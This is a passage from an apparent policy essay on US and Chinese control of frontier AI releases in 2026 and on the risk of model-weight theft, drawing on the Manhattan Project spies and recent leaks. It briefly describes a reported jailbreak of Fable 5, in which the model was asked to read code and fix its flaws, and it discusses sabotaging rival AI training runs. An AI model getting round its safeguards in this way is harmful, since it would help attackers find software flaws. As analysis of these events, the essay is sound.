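3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get the model early.

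The 30 days end when the selected partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer only rules out using that section as the authority to license models, so it is narrower than a promise not to license them. A later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

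The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and that developers could decline to take part. Federal systems would also accumulate sensitive details about the most capable models, which could make those systems a target for attackers. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the ordinary rulemaking process.

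### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By June, Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and a public version called Fable 5. On 12 June, the government sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality.

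The letter did not explain the danger in detail. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

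Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government never published its own account. Anthropic also said that the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials had a chance to raise concerns before hundreds of millions of people had access to the model.

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly issued the letter containing the order. The act lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often done this through "is informed" letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to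 China. Export law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains why the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff.

Using this power against Fable raises several doubts. Earlier letters usually concerned particular customers who might be involved in weapons work, but this one covered every foreigner in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented. If the government was worried about a method for finding software flaws, the connection to weapons of mass destruction is unclear. It is also debatable whether answering a customer's question is an export, because the customer never receives the model's weights.

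A court might also have asked whether Congress meant to give Commerce this authority. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance, and Congress has not explicitly given any agency the power to license AI models. If judges treated a model's software or answers as speech, the government would have to meet further requirements, such as clear standards and a prompt decision. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a lawsuit would probably have had to rest on the Constitution. Anthropic complied, and no court ruled on any of these questions.

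Lutnick let a small group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls entirely on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the export-control term for the danger that a product reaches the wrong people, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

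### How the practice spread to OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House asked OpenAI to start with a small group, and on 26 June the company opened a limited preview to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. The delay lasted about twelve days, and Altman had publicly described it as bad news.

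Some of Trump's allies disliked this as much as the companies did. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the country was abandoning a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

In July, CNBC, citing two unnamed sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need government approval for their lists of trusted partners, which the companies had previously chosen themselves. One of the sources expected officials to make the decisions through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for information about software flaws, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told reporters that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

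### The secret framework and the public accord

On 4 August the White House met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss the voluntary framework that the June order required. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that there was no plan to make the details public. Officials finalized the framework that month. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), groups from the left and right asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework.

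It was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could matter a good deal for safety, since Britain's AISI helped test Fable's safeguards.

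The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had largely left out open-source developers when it previewed the framework. A large company that has read the rules can design its next release to satisfy them, while a newcomer has to guess what they require.

Trump took a gentler approach in public. On 29 September, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws or regulations. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI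 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The same day, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (White House, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*).

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president used the occasion to defend working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Two weeks later, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), by Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" by the White House and leading companies as a path to self-regulation. The article added that the commitment left other questions about governing advanced models unanswered.

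On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave it a broad mission of keeping America ahead and consulting the public, but announced no new powers over model releases.

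The accord followed months of real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, but it was much milder than the June directive, which followed a report of a possible jailbreak. So the severity of the government's measures did not depend simply on how much harm AI had done. Officials may have learned from the disruption in June, or grown more worried about Chinese competition over the summer. They may also have been unusually willing to act against Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February. The comparison is uncertain because the unpublished framework might be considerably stricter than the accord.

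### Licensing or cooperation

The fullest case for the critics' reading is the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that once the government had taken Fable offline, every other developer knew what might happen if it refused a request, so OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6 was voluntary in name only. In his view, officials can now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public gets it, without a statute or a public rule. They could, for example, secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. Or they could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor in which the president's family had invested release its own.

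These examples are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that officials did either thing. Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing before Fable's launch, which weakens the argument that the administration was punishing it for failing to comply. Whatever the reason for the directive, it could still have frightened other companies, if anything more so because cooperating had not protected Anthropic.

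The administration says in its defence that the security risk was real and that companies had their own good reasons to help. A White House spokeswoman described the June order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The security risk is hard to dispute, since Anthropic itself had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair statutory process. Conner accepts that an administration may need to restrict a model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

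The disagreement is therefore more about how the government decides whether to stop a release than about whether it should ever stop one. With ordinary licensing, a company can read the requirements, apply, get an answer by a deadline and appeal a refusal. None of these features was publicly visible in the American arrangement. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick had "effectively" created a licensing regime, which fits the eighteen days in June when Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign customers. The evidence for the period since is weaker. It consists of OpenAI's statement that it limited its preview at the government's request, Anthropic's commitments on future models, and CNBC's two sources. That is enough to conclude that officials strongly influenced releases, but not that every advanced model now needs their permission.

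### Could a government do the same to open-weight models?

The June directive worked because Anthropic could switch Fable off. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once it is published, so a government that wants this kind of control has to act before publication.

This also makes the American approach unstable. CNBC's report about partner lists came out the day Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Officials were deciding who could use the best American models while a roughly as capable Chinese model was about to be available to everyone. Sacks took K3 as a reason to loosen control, warning that the United States would lose the race by burdening itself with rules that other countries ignored. But K3 could equally be a reason to extend control to open models, starting with the ban on Chinese ones that some officials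 reportedly considered.

Such a ban would have made American firms less dependent on Chinese developers, and perhaps reduced the risk of hidden flaws in their software. It would have done little to prevent misuse, because criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services would have ignored it. Companies that obeyed would have had fewer alternatives to the large closed developers, a danger the Nvidia letter emphasized.

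Requiring a licence to export American open models would prevent developers from publishing them, because published weights are available to every country at once. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already freely available to the public, and even the Biden administration's controls on model weights exempted published ones. Congress or the Commerce Department could remove that exemption, but the constitutional objection about speech is strongest against a ban on publication. The rule also would not stop a Chinese company from releasing its own model.

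Amodei has proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would avoid some of these difficulties because most open models could still be released. But they would only help with American releases unless other governments required similar tests, and they would give somebody the power to decide that a model had failed. Conner wants any restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, to be public and open to challenge in court.

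The Chinese government is better placed to control the release of Chinese models. On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Developers would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use one through a website, app or programming interface. The June directive did almost the reverse by cutting off foreigners' remote access to models whose weights had never left Anthropic's control.

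The exemption protects models already released, which no government could recall. But if the simplified licences apply to new open releases, officials in Beijing could delay or refuse the next Kimi model. The commerce ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims and expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A strict version of these rules could slow proliferation more than anything Washington has considered, because it would give one government a say over many of the world's most capable open models.

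### How well the sequence fits the ratchet

After a closed developer announced a dangerous ability, an American government that had campaigned against AI regulation began restricting models within about two months. Path one begins with an open release and a misuse disaster, but neither caused these measures. This weakens the idea that open models are what bring on government control. It also suggests that a less serious event than path one assumes may be enough to lead to emergency powers, since officials acted before anyone had died or lost a hospital. But they did not ban open models that summer, when the case for a ban was most prominent.

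The events after 12 June look much like the partial retreat Higgs described. The government took a drastic power and gave most of it up after eighteen days, but did not return to where it had been in March. It still had Anthropic's promises about future models and could still threaten to renew licensing. Officials also had a say in GPT-5.6's launch after lifting the controls on Fable.

Several conditions that help a power last are present. Neither the June order nor the threat of AI-assisted hacking has an end date. Most of the public cannot see the drawbacks of a framework it has not read, and the largest developers may gain from knowing rules that smaller ones do not. Other conditions are missing so far. No court has approved the arrangement, and it has no single agency with its own staff and budget to defend it. The government has used these powers for only a few months, too short a time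 for people to regard them as normal.

If officials are still approving models years from now, the reason may be changes in technology rather than a ratchet. Posner and Vermeule attribute the growth of executive power largely to such changes, and their explanation fits this case well. Mythos differed from a passing emergency such as a war or a bank run because later models will probably be even better at hacking. A government might have wanted to inspect them anyway, so the June directive may only have made inspections start sooner.

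The arrangement could also disappear quickly. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it, and a future president could revoke Trump's. But revoking the order would not affect the 2018 export law, which Commerce apparently used to take a commercial AI model away from its customers without having to defend the decision in court. A later administration could use the law again, as Roosevelt did with the wartime law of 1917.

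## Why a single large AI project attracts theft

The second path begins with centralization instead of an open release. A single large project would be a more valuable target than any current AI company, but it would probably be better protected, so whether theft becomes more likely depends on which effect is larger.

### What a merger would do to security

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared these effects in Forethought's analysis of a single Western AGI project. Each leading company now runs its own security system and holds its own models, so a merger would leave fewer systems and models to protect. The merged project would have more money for security than any single company has, and its close ties to the US government would give it access to the best government defences. If attackers behaved as they did before the merger, Hadshar and Davidson would expect security to improve.

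Attackers would probably try harder to steal a single project's weights, because the weights would be worth more to them. A thief mainly gains the time it would have taken to build an equally good model, which is not very long while open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a merged project used its combined computing power to get two years ahead, stealing its weights could save a rival two years. A merger might not produce such a lead, since Hadshar and Davidson also expect more bureaucracy and perhaps less innovation. A single project would also have less reason to sell access to its best models, because it would have no Western competitors to keep up with. Outsiders who could once have paid to use a model, or distilled it, might then be able to get its abilities only by stealing it.

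Attacks might also start earlier, before the project had finished its defences. One reader objected that early models are hardly worth stealing because they are not yet dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson replied that they doubted strong security would be in place by the time the models became dangerous, with or without a merger.

A very large project might have more points of entry than several smaller ones. The number of security systems grows with the number of projects, but the number of employees and buildings grows with the projects' total size. In one of the researchers' hypothetical examples, three companies with 100 employees each become a government project with 1,000. Any of the 1,000 could be a spy or open a malicious email. The same reader pointed out that a merger that kept the same 300 people would not have this problem. But a government that merged its companies to beat China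 would probably hire more people too.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that more people would try harder to steal them, and that nobody knows which effect is larger. They are a little more definite that better security would keep out criminals and weaker states before it kept out China, which has some of the world's most capable hackers and would have the strongest motive. Merging projects is therefore more likely to reduce the number of successful thieves than to stop China.

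### Three projects or one

Some readers thought this analysis was too favorable to the alternative of having several projects. If they all have the same dangerous capability, a thief needs to steal it from only one, so it is only as secure as the least secure project. More people would also know the secrets and could leak them.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one theft is 27.1%. A single project is therefore safer by this measure as long as its own chance of theft is below 27.1%, which is more than twice the chance for any one of the three.

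Now suppose that the 10% comes from one serious attack on each project every year, which makes three attacks in total. A merger improves the defences, but it also attracts more attacks. The table gives the chance that at least one attack on the merged project succeeds, for two levels of improvement:

| Attacks a year on the merged project | If each has an 8% chance of success | If each has a 5% chance of success |
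|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| 6 | 39.4% | 26.5% |
| 7 | 44.2% | 30.2% |

If defences improve by the smaller amount, one extra attack a year is enough to make the merged project worse than the three separate ones. If defences become twice as good, the merged project keeps its advantage until the number of attacks more than doubles. Stronger attacks would have a similar effect to more frequent ones, since each would be more likely to succeed.

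The assumption that the three companies' risks are independent favours the merger. If all three relied on the same flawed software, one method of attack might work on all of them or on none. In the extreme case, the chance of at least one loss would be 10% instead of 27.1%, and a merged project would reduce the risk only if its own chance of loss were below 10%.

The argument about the weakest project also supports improving that project's security instead of merging the projects. If one company has a 30% chance of losing its weights and two others have a 2% chance each, the chance that at least one loses them is about 33%, nearly all of it from the first company. Bringing that company up to the others' standard would cut the total to about 6%. Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could do this by providing strong security to several projects or requiring it of them. The weakest-project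 argument for merging is strongest if governments can't or won't enforce such a standard.

The harm from theft also depends on what is stolen, not just on how often it happens. Three competing companies may have fairly similar models, none far ahead of what rivals already have. The merged project might lose its weights less often, but each loss could do much more damage.

### How the fear of being shut out changes a rival's choices

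A government whose AI developers are a few months behind can wait, buy access to foreign models and catch up. It has much less reason to wait if it believes that a single foreign project is about to build superintelligence and keep it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would accept this. A country that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. If it lost control of the system, those rivals would still be in danger.

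A frightened rival has roughly four options. It can race by putting more money and computing power into its own project, but it may still lose. It can sabotage the leader, which delays the leader without giving the rival any new abilities. It can bargain for limits or shared access, which requires a way to check that the other side keeps its promises. Or it can steal the leader's model weights. Theft costs far less than racing, is less likely than a missile strike to start a war, doesn't depend on trust, and directly narrows the gap. One commenter on an article about the subject suggested that stealing weights is itself a kind of attack on the leader's project, since the leader loses its advantage even though its computers are untouched.

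In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang concentrate on sabotage. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that seeks AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Each side would know this, so neither would try. The paper opposes a single national project that aims for a monopoly, because the project would be expected to provoke such sabotage.

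Critics doubt that sabotage is much of a threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage would also be extremely risky, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, adds in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage usually only delays a project, because developers track a model's progress closely during training and can restart from an earlier saved version. The paper's author had seen players in two war games sabotage each other's AI projects many times without ever stopping one.

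These objections make theft look more attractive by comparison. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that doing so might keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They offer this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would lead to world domination.

Deterrence also requires spying, which is hard to separate from theft. A state that plans to sabotage a dangerous project has to know how far along it is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that the access used to monitor a rival's systems could also be used to copy its secrets. A government that discovers an intruder may not be able to tell whether the intruder came to monitor or to steal, and may assume the worse.

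Better security would help against theft but could make the other options more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja's (2025) reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggests that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer to start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain as a deterrent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for governments to observe and sabotage each other's projects. It is hard to see how anyone would keep security within that narrow range, since a flaw left open for a foreign intelligence service is also open to anyone else who finds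 it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say states already have the motive and means to sabotage one another, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make such sabotage less chaotic. They also think deterrence can lead to bargaining, because governments rarely accept inspections unless they fear the alternative.

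Others would start with reassurance. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes itself harder to attack and keeps up in AI development. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would leave a rival helpless. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise recommend preparing to withstand whatever other countries build instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

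If Mazarr is right about the pace, rivals have less reason to fear being shut out, and so less extra motive for theft. But governments act on what they believe, and a country that publicly merged its AI companies in order to win would lead its rivals to expect to be shut out. They would then have reason to try theft, and probably to race as well. Espionage is already routine, so a government could try to steal the weights without being convinced that superintelligence was near.

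### The spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project is the obvious historical test because it was also a merger. Britain decided in 1941 to work on an atomic bomb, and the 1943 Quebec Agreement brought British and Canadian scientists into the American effort. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, Soviet intelligence heard of the British decision within days and learned about the Manhattan Project before the FBI did.

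The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team. The British had vouched for his background and the Americans did no further checks, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In New York he worked on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the type of uranium that a bomb needs. The Americans had built three uranium plants, each using a different process, because they did not know which would work best. Gaseous diffusion proved far superior, so Fuchs's information could help the Soviet Union avoid some expensive mistakes. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. He passed on detailed figures about the weapons and also knew the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

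David Greenglass, an Army sergeant and machinist at Los Alamos, made moulds for the shaped explosives that squeeze a bomb's plutonium core until it detonates. He gave a courier sketches of this work and a list of colleagues who might agree to spy. He testified that he had also passed on a diagram of the bomb with a written explanation. He had learned far more than his job required.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, independently told Soviet agents about the same method of detonation. The committee's study does not name him among the known spies. The public learned of his role only in the mid-1990s, when the US government released Soviet messages it had decoded decades earlier, as Pruitt recounts for History.com. Historians identified a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer (the subject of *Oscar Seborer*), only in 2019. A lack of publicly confirmed thefts of model weights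 is therefore weak evidence that nobody has stolen any.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union are surprisingly close:

| Source of the estimate | Whose spying | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1950 | Fuchs | One to two years |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | Fuchs, Greenglass and two others | At least 18 months |
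| Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the Soviet programme | Spies such as Fuchs | One or two years at most |
| Estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 1994 | All the Western scientists who passed secrets | About two years |

Dean's figure comes from a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, and Flerov's from Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). The last figure is in a publication of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that nuclear scientists founded after the war. American officials had some reason to exaggerate the damage and Flerov had some reason to play it down, so their agreement makes the figure more credible. The figure is still imprecise because nobody can observe how the Soviet programme would have gone without the spies.

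In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian explains why the secrets did not save more time. Soviet physicists were already good enough to work out for themselves that a bomb might need only about 10 kilograms of uranium. A British report on how to build one reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. The programme was still small in May 1945, and Stalin made it an emergency priority only after the United States bombed Hiroshima. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. A Soviet team found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which reportedly saved a year in building the first reactor, as much as the lowest estimate of the time Fuchs saved.

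Stealing a model's weights would save a thief much more work than Klaus Fuchs saved the Soviet bomb project. Soviet engineers learned from Fuchs what to build, but they still had to build it. Weights are the finished product, and whoever has them needs only enough chips to run the model. Chips are therefore the nearest equivalent to uranium, since a country without many of them could run few copies of what it stole. Weights also go out of date, so a thief who didn't learn how the project trained its model might fall behind again within months and have to steal the next one.

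The Manhattan Project shows that a well-funded secret project can lose its most important secrets to several spies at once. It is weaker evidence that concentration caused the spying, because Soviet intelligence sought military secrets of every kind and was already spying on the British programme before it merged with the American one. The merger did leave the allies exposed to the least careful partner's weak security, since the others relied on its vetting, and Fuchs got into Los Alamos this way.

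Concentration may also have given some insiders a reason to spy. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that some of the scientists who passed secrets wanted a balance of terror, because they feared what might happen if only one side had the bomb. If so, the American monopoly helped motivate the spying that ended it. Guards and passwords are of limited use against insiders, who already have access.

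### What the Soviet test changed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years earlier than American officials had predicted, according to The Nation. The United States responded to the loss of its monopoly by pressing ahead with a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. Its supporters argued after the Soviet test that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Fuchs confessed in London in January 1950, and four days later President Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to go on developing the hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open whether the confession affected that order, but says it definitely influenced a second one.

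American secrecy also became stricter. A 1946 law had already stopped most sharing of atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain. Talks about restoring some of that cooperation were under way when Fuchs confessed, and his case helped end them. In March 1950, American officials proposed that allied governments be required to submit a written report on anyone they cleared for atomic work, instead of just vouching for them. Within months, Harry Gold, who had carried papers for both Fuchs and Greenglass, was arrested, and then so was Greenglass. Suspicion also spread to innocent physicists.

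Much the same could happen after a theft of model weights. The government that lost them might restrict who could work on AI, cut off its allies and speed up work on its next model. Its project would then be even more concentrated, with a greater lead to protect. Some of the restrictions might be sensible, as better vetting was in 1950, but they would come too late to undo the theft and could strengthen the rival's fear of being shut out.

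### Theft by a state and spread to the public

A government that stole an advanced model's weights would have reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would reveal the theft and give the same abilities to its other rivals, its domestic opponents and criminals. The Soviet Union had similar reasons not to publish Fuchs's reports. It put its bomb designers in closed towns and guarded their work as closely as the Americans had guarded theirs. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers it implausible that a developer could secure its weights against a superpower, but suggests that a public release may be worse than theft by a rival state.

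This breaks path two into two very different outcomes. If China stole an American project's weights and kept them secret, the project would have lost its monopoly, but a terrorist would be no closer to having the model. The path reaches misuse by small groups only if the capability spreads again. That could happen without anyone choosing it, since a second holder is a second place to steal from. If each holder has an independent 10% yearly chance of losing the weights to someone who would spread them, the combined chance is 19%. If the thief guards them less carefully and has a 30% chance, it is 37%. (These figures are invented too.)

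A state might also share what it stole. The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s before withdrawing its support, and China tested its own bomb in 1964. No terrorist group has obtained a nuclear weapon, but uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to process, and AI has no similar protection. A government could send a model to an ally or a hacking group in minutes. It might even publish a modified version if it cared more about undercutting the leader's business or getting other countries to adopt its technology than about keeping the advantage to itself.

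An insider who objected to one project's monopoly on AI could give the model directly to the public by posting its weights online. In the 1940s, a scientist who objected to an American monopoly on the bomb could do little with a design except give it to another government, because only a government could build one.

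## Leaks, theft and copying from closed AI developers

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known. Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model, obtained source code and trade secrets from closed developers, and copied some of their models' abilities through distillation. Some weights have also leaked, but only those of models that were less capable than the best at the time.

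### The weights that leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a link to download them on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies were already circulating. That July Meta released the next version openly.

In January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said Miqu was a compressed version of an old Mistral model that an employee of an early customer had leaked.

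In both cases the developer had given copies of the weights to outsiders, which leading closed developers seldom do.

No theft from a leading developer is publicly known, but this is only partly reassuring because a company may not notice a theft or may not announce it. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from The New York Times more than a year later.

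### Unauthorized use of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access because the model was so good at hacking. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed that a few people in a private online chat had begun using it on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak at the AI training company Mercor to guess where the model was.

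The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its story, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond the contractor's systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

The group never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access, which limits the harm but does not undo it. Mythos had already found thousands of unknown software flaws in testing, and a malicious group could have spent those two weeks looking for more and kept the results.

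Anthropic had given access to 11 launch partners and about 40 other organizations. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people therefore probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must have got in already. If hobbyists could get in, Chinese intelligence probably could have too, but there is no public evidence that it did.

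The chat was devoted to gathering information about unreleased models, so Mythos's restricted status was probably part of the appeal. This gives path two a little support, but curious hobbyists are very different from a government that fears another country's monopoly on superintelligence.

### Source code and trade secrets

A week before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that the leak contained about 500,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Anthropic had uploaded the original code to a public site for sharing software, along with the finished version that computers run. It blamed "human error, not a security breach" and said no sensitive customer data had leaked. The company had made a similar mistake with an early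 version in February 2025.

The code was for the *harness*, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. The leak did not include Claude's weights, but it could still help a competitor. Some of Claude Code's ability comes from the harness, and a developer could build a similar one around an open-weight model.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors said the material described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese startup was trying to recruit him when the thefts began.

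In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). In his ruling, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less a day, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities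 over trade secret theft*).

The case is worrying partly because the theft was clumsy, yet Ding copied documents for almost a year and still worked at Google the following December. Secrets like these can also stay useful longer than weights, since they could help a rival train its next model.

### The October 2026 cases

On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind a television in a conference room that executives used. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in 2025. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

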